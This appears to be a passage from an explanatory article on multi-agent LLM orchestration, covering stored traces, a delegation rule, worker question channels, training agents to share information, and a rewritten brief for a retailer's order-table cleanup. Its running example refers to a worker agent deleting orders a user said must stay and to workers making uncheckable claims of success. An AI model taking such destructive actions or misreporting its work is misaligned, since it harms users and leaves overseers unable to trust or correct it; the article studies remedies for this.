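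A design like this would also let an orchestrator check a worker's trace when the worker's report looks doubtful. The trace would use no tokens until the orchestrator checked it. In the retailer example, the orchestrator could search the stored conversation for "orders" before approving a deletion and find Dana's message even after compaction. But a stored original helps only if an agent looks for it, and Ehrlich and Blackman say they can't guarantee that agents will.

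The benchmark results don't show how often agents reopen old messages. On OOLONG, Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, both with Claude Opus 4.6, though Claude Code scored slightly higher at the two shortest input lengths. Volt's lead comes largely from sending items to separate model calls, and reopening old messages contributes little.

### A limit on passing work down

A worker that can start its own workers might hand its entire task to another worker with the same brief, which might do the same. Nobody would then do the work, and each handoff could lose context.

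In *LCM*, before a worker can start another, it must state which part of the job it is handing off and which part it will do itself. If it can't name anything it is keeping, the software rejects the request with an instruction to do the work directly. The retailer's cleaning worker couldn't delegate all of "clean up the orders table", but it could delegate copying old orders to an archive while keeping the job of checking the copy and removing the originals.

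The rule has three exemptions. The main agent may hand over everything because no parent agent gave it the task. Workers that can only read and search are exempt because they can't start other workers. Splitting a job into independent pieces that run side by side is also exempt because it doesn't add another layer of delegation.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each layer must have less to do than the one above, so the chain must end even without a fixed limit on its depth. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests, but they didn't run the system without the rule for comparison. An agent could also satisfy the rule by keeping a trivial duty, such as forwarding the result. The two statements add only a few tokens and may make the division of work clearer, but they don't ensure that the next worker receives the facts it needs.

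### A channel for workers' questions

If the worker can ask the orchestrator questions while the task is running, it can get a missing detail without guessing. Giving agents a tool for asking questions clearly raised their success on the incomplete tool-use tasks in *LHAW*. Each question adds at least one model call, and the orchestrator must either know the answer or ask the user.

Letting workers ask questions works best when the target is unclear or an input is missing, because the worker can tell that something is absent. Agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked about missing constraints, so the brief still has to include the known limits, even when workers can ask.

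### Training agents to share and delegate

These remedies all depend on the judgment of whichever model writes the brief, answers a question or reports a result. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve that judgment in small models by rewarding useful messages.

In their training game, two to four agents have to choose the best of four options, each rated poor, average or good on five attributes. Every agent sees only part of the table. Because the full table is known, software can calculate the probability Pᵢ that each agent i would give the correct option, based on the ratings it has received. The team's total surprise at the correct answer, in bits, is:

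−(log₂ P₁ + log₂ P₂ + …)

An agent earns a reward when its message lowers this total. If the message raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each listener's surprise falls from two bits to one, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone has is worth nothing. For asking a question, an agent earns the reward that a truthful answer would bring. To discourage agents from making up ratings, a rating earns a positive reward only if it is correct and the speaker had evidence for it. Agents also earn rewards for using what they receive in their own choices and sums.

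After about 15 hours of training each, all three models improved on HiddenBench, which they had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 64.6% to 71.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.9% to 40.0% for Gemma 3 4B. Models trained in the same game with a reward only for the team's final answer reached 67.3%, 66.5% and 41.2%, respectively. Rewarding individual messages therefore helped the two Qwen models but not Gemma on this benchmark.

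For one question, four agents had to name the Eminem album that included vocals from the singer who released the album *Unapologetic*. Before training, the Qwen3-8B agent with the relevant paragraph never mentioned its contents, and all four agents gave the wrong album. After training, another agent identified the singer as Rihanna and said what information was still missing. The agent with the paragraph supplied that information, and the team answered correctly.

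The evidence on whether training made agents withhold less is mixed. On HiddenBench, the share of private facts that agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. But when GPT-5 mini labelled conversations from three benchmarks with the MAST categories, it found withheld information in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% after. Going ahead without clarification fell from 36.4% to 32.0%, and ignoring another agent's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%.

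Chen and colleagues explain that the first measure counts facts and the second judges whole conversations. If a team discloses two of its four private facts instead of one, the first figure doubles, but the conversation may still deserve the same label. The judge may also have missed cases, given how few facts Gemma disclosed. Agents still left out many relevant facts after training. The agents were equal partners in short discussions, so the results don't show that an orchestrator trained this way would write better briefs.

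*AOrchestra* trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator by having it imitate about 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash dividing tasks, choosing context and selecting tools. With Gemini 3 Flash as the worker, accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5%. An untrained Gemini 3 Flash orchestrator reached 80.0%.

The trained orchestrator also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying more often rather than delegating better. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of a Gemini 3 Flash orchestrator's runs and revised its instructions to balance accuracy and cost. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, and cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. Neither experiment measured how often briefs omitted something the worker needed.

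### The retailer's brief, rewritten

The retailer's orchestrator wrote, "Clean up the orders table: remove everything older than three years." The version below uses only facts the orchestrator had or could arrange before starting the worker.

| Part | New text | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Do not delete, move or change any order from the forty customers in refund_case.csv. Dana, who is responsible for this table, wrote that these orders must stay because of an open refund case. Only Dana can lift this limit. | The loss of the forty customers' orders, and a later guess that the exception has expired |
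| Goal | The nightly backup is still running when the shop opens. Make it faster by moving other orders older than three years to an archive that the nightly backup skips. | A permanent deletion that the manager never needed |
| History | One large delete command locked the table and stopped the website from taking orders for two minutes. Work in small batches. | A second outage |
| Other workers | The five-year sales report is finished. No other agent is using this table. | A report that silently omits two years |
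| Tools | Use the maintenance login. It can't change the forty customers' orders. | Damage if the worker overlooks the limit |
| Questions | If another order has a note about a refund or dispute, leave it in place and ask me. | A guess about an exception that nobody mentioned |
| Report | State how many orders you moved, which you left and why, what you checked, and anything that failed or remains unfinished. Save the full log in archive_log.txt. | A claim of success that the orchestrator can't check |

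The new text is about 160 words long, or roughly 200 tokens. A worker that takes 50 steps would process it 50 times, or about 10,000 tokens in total. The line about other workers adds delay, because the orchestrator has to let the sales report finish before it starts the archiving. A reviewer would need the first two parts as well.

The first part is the hardest to write because the orchestrator must recognise that Dana's earlier message about refunds also applies to a task about backups. A required field for limits prompts the orchestrator to search the conversation before it delegates.
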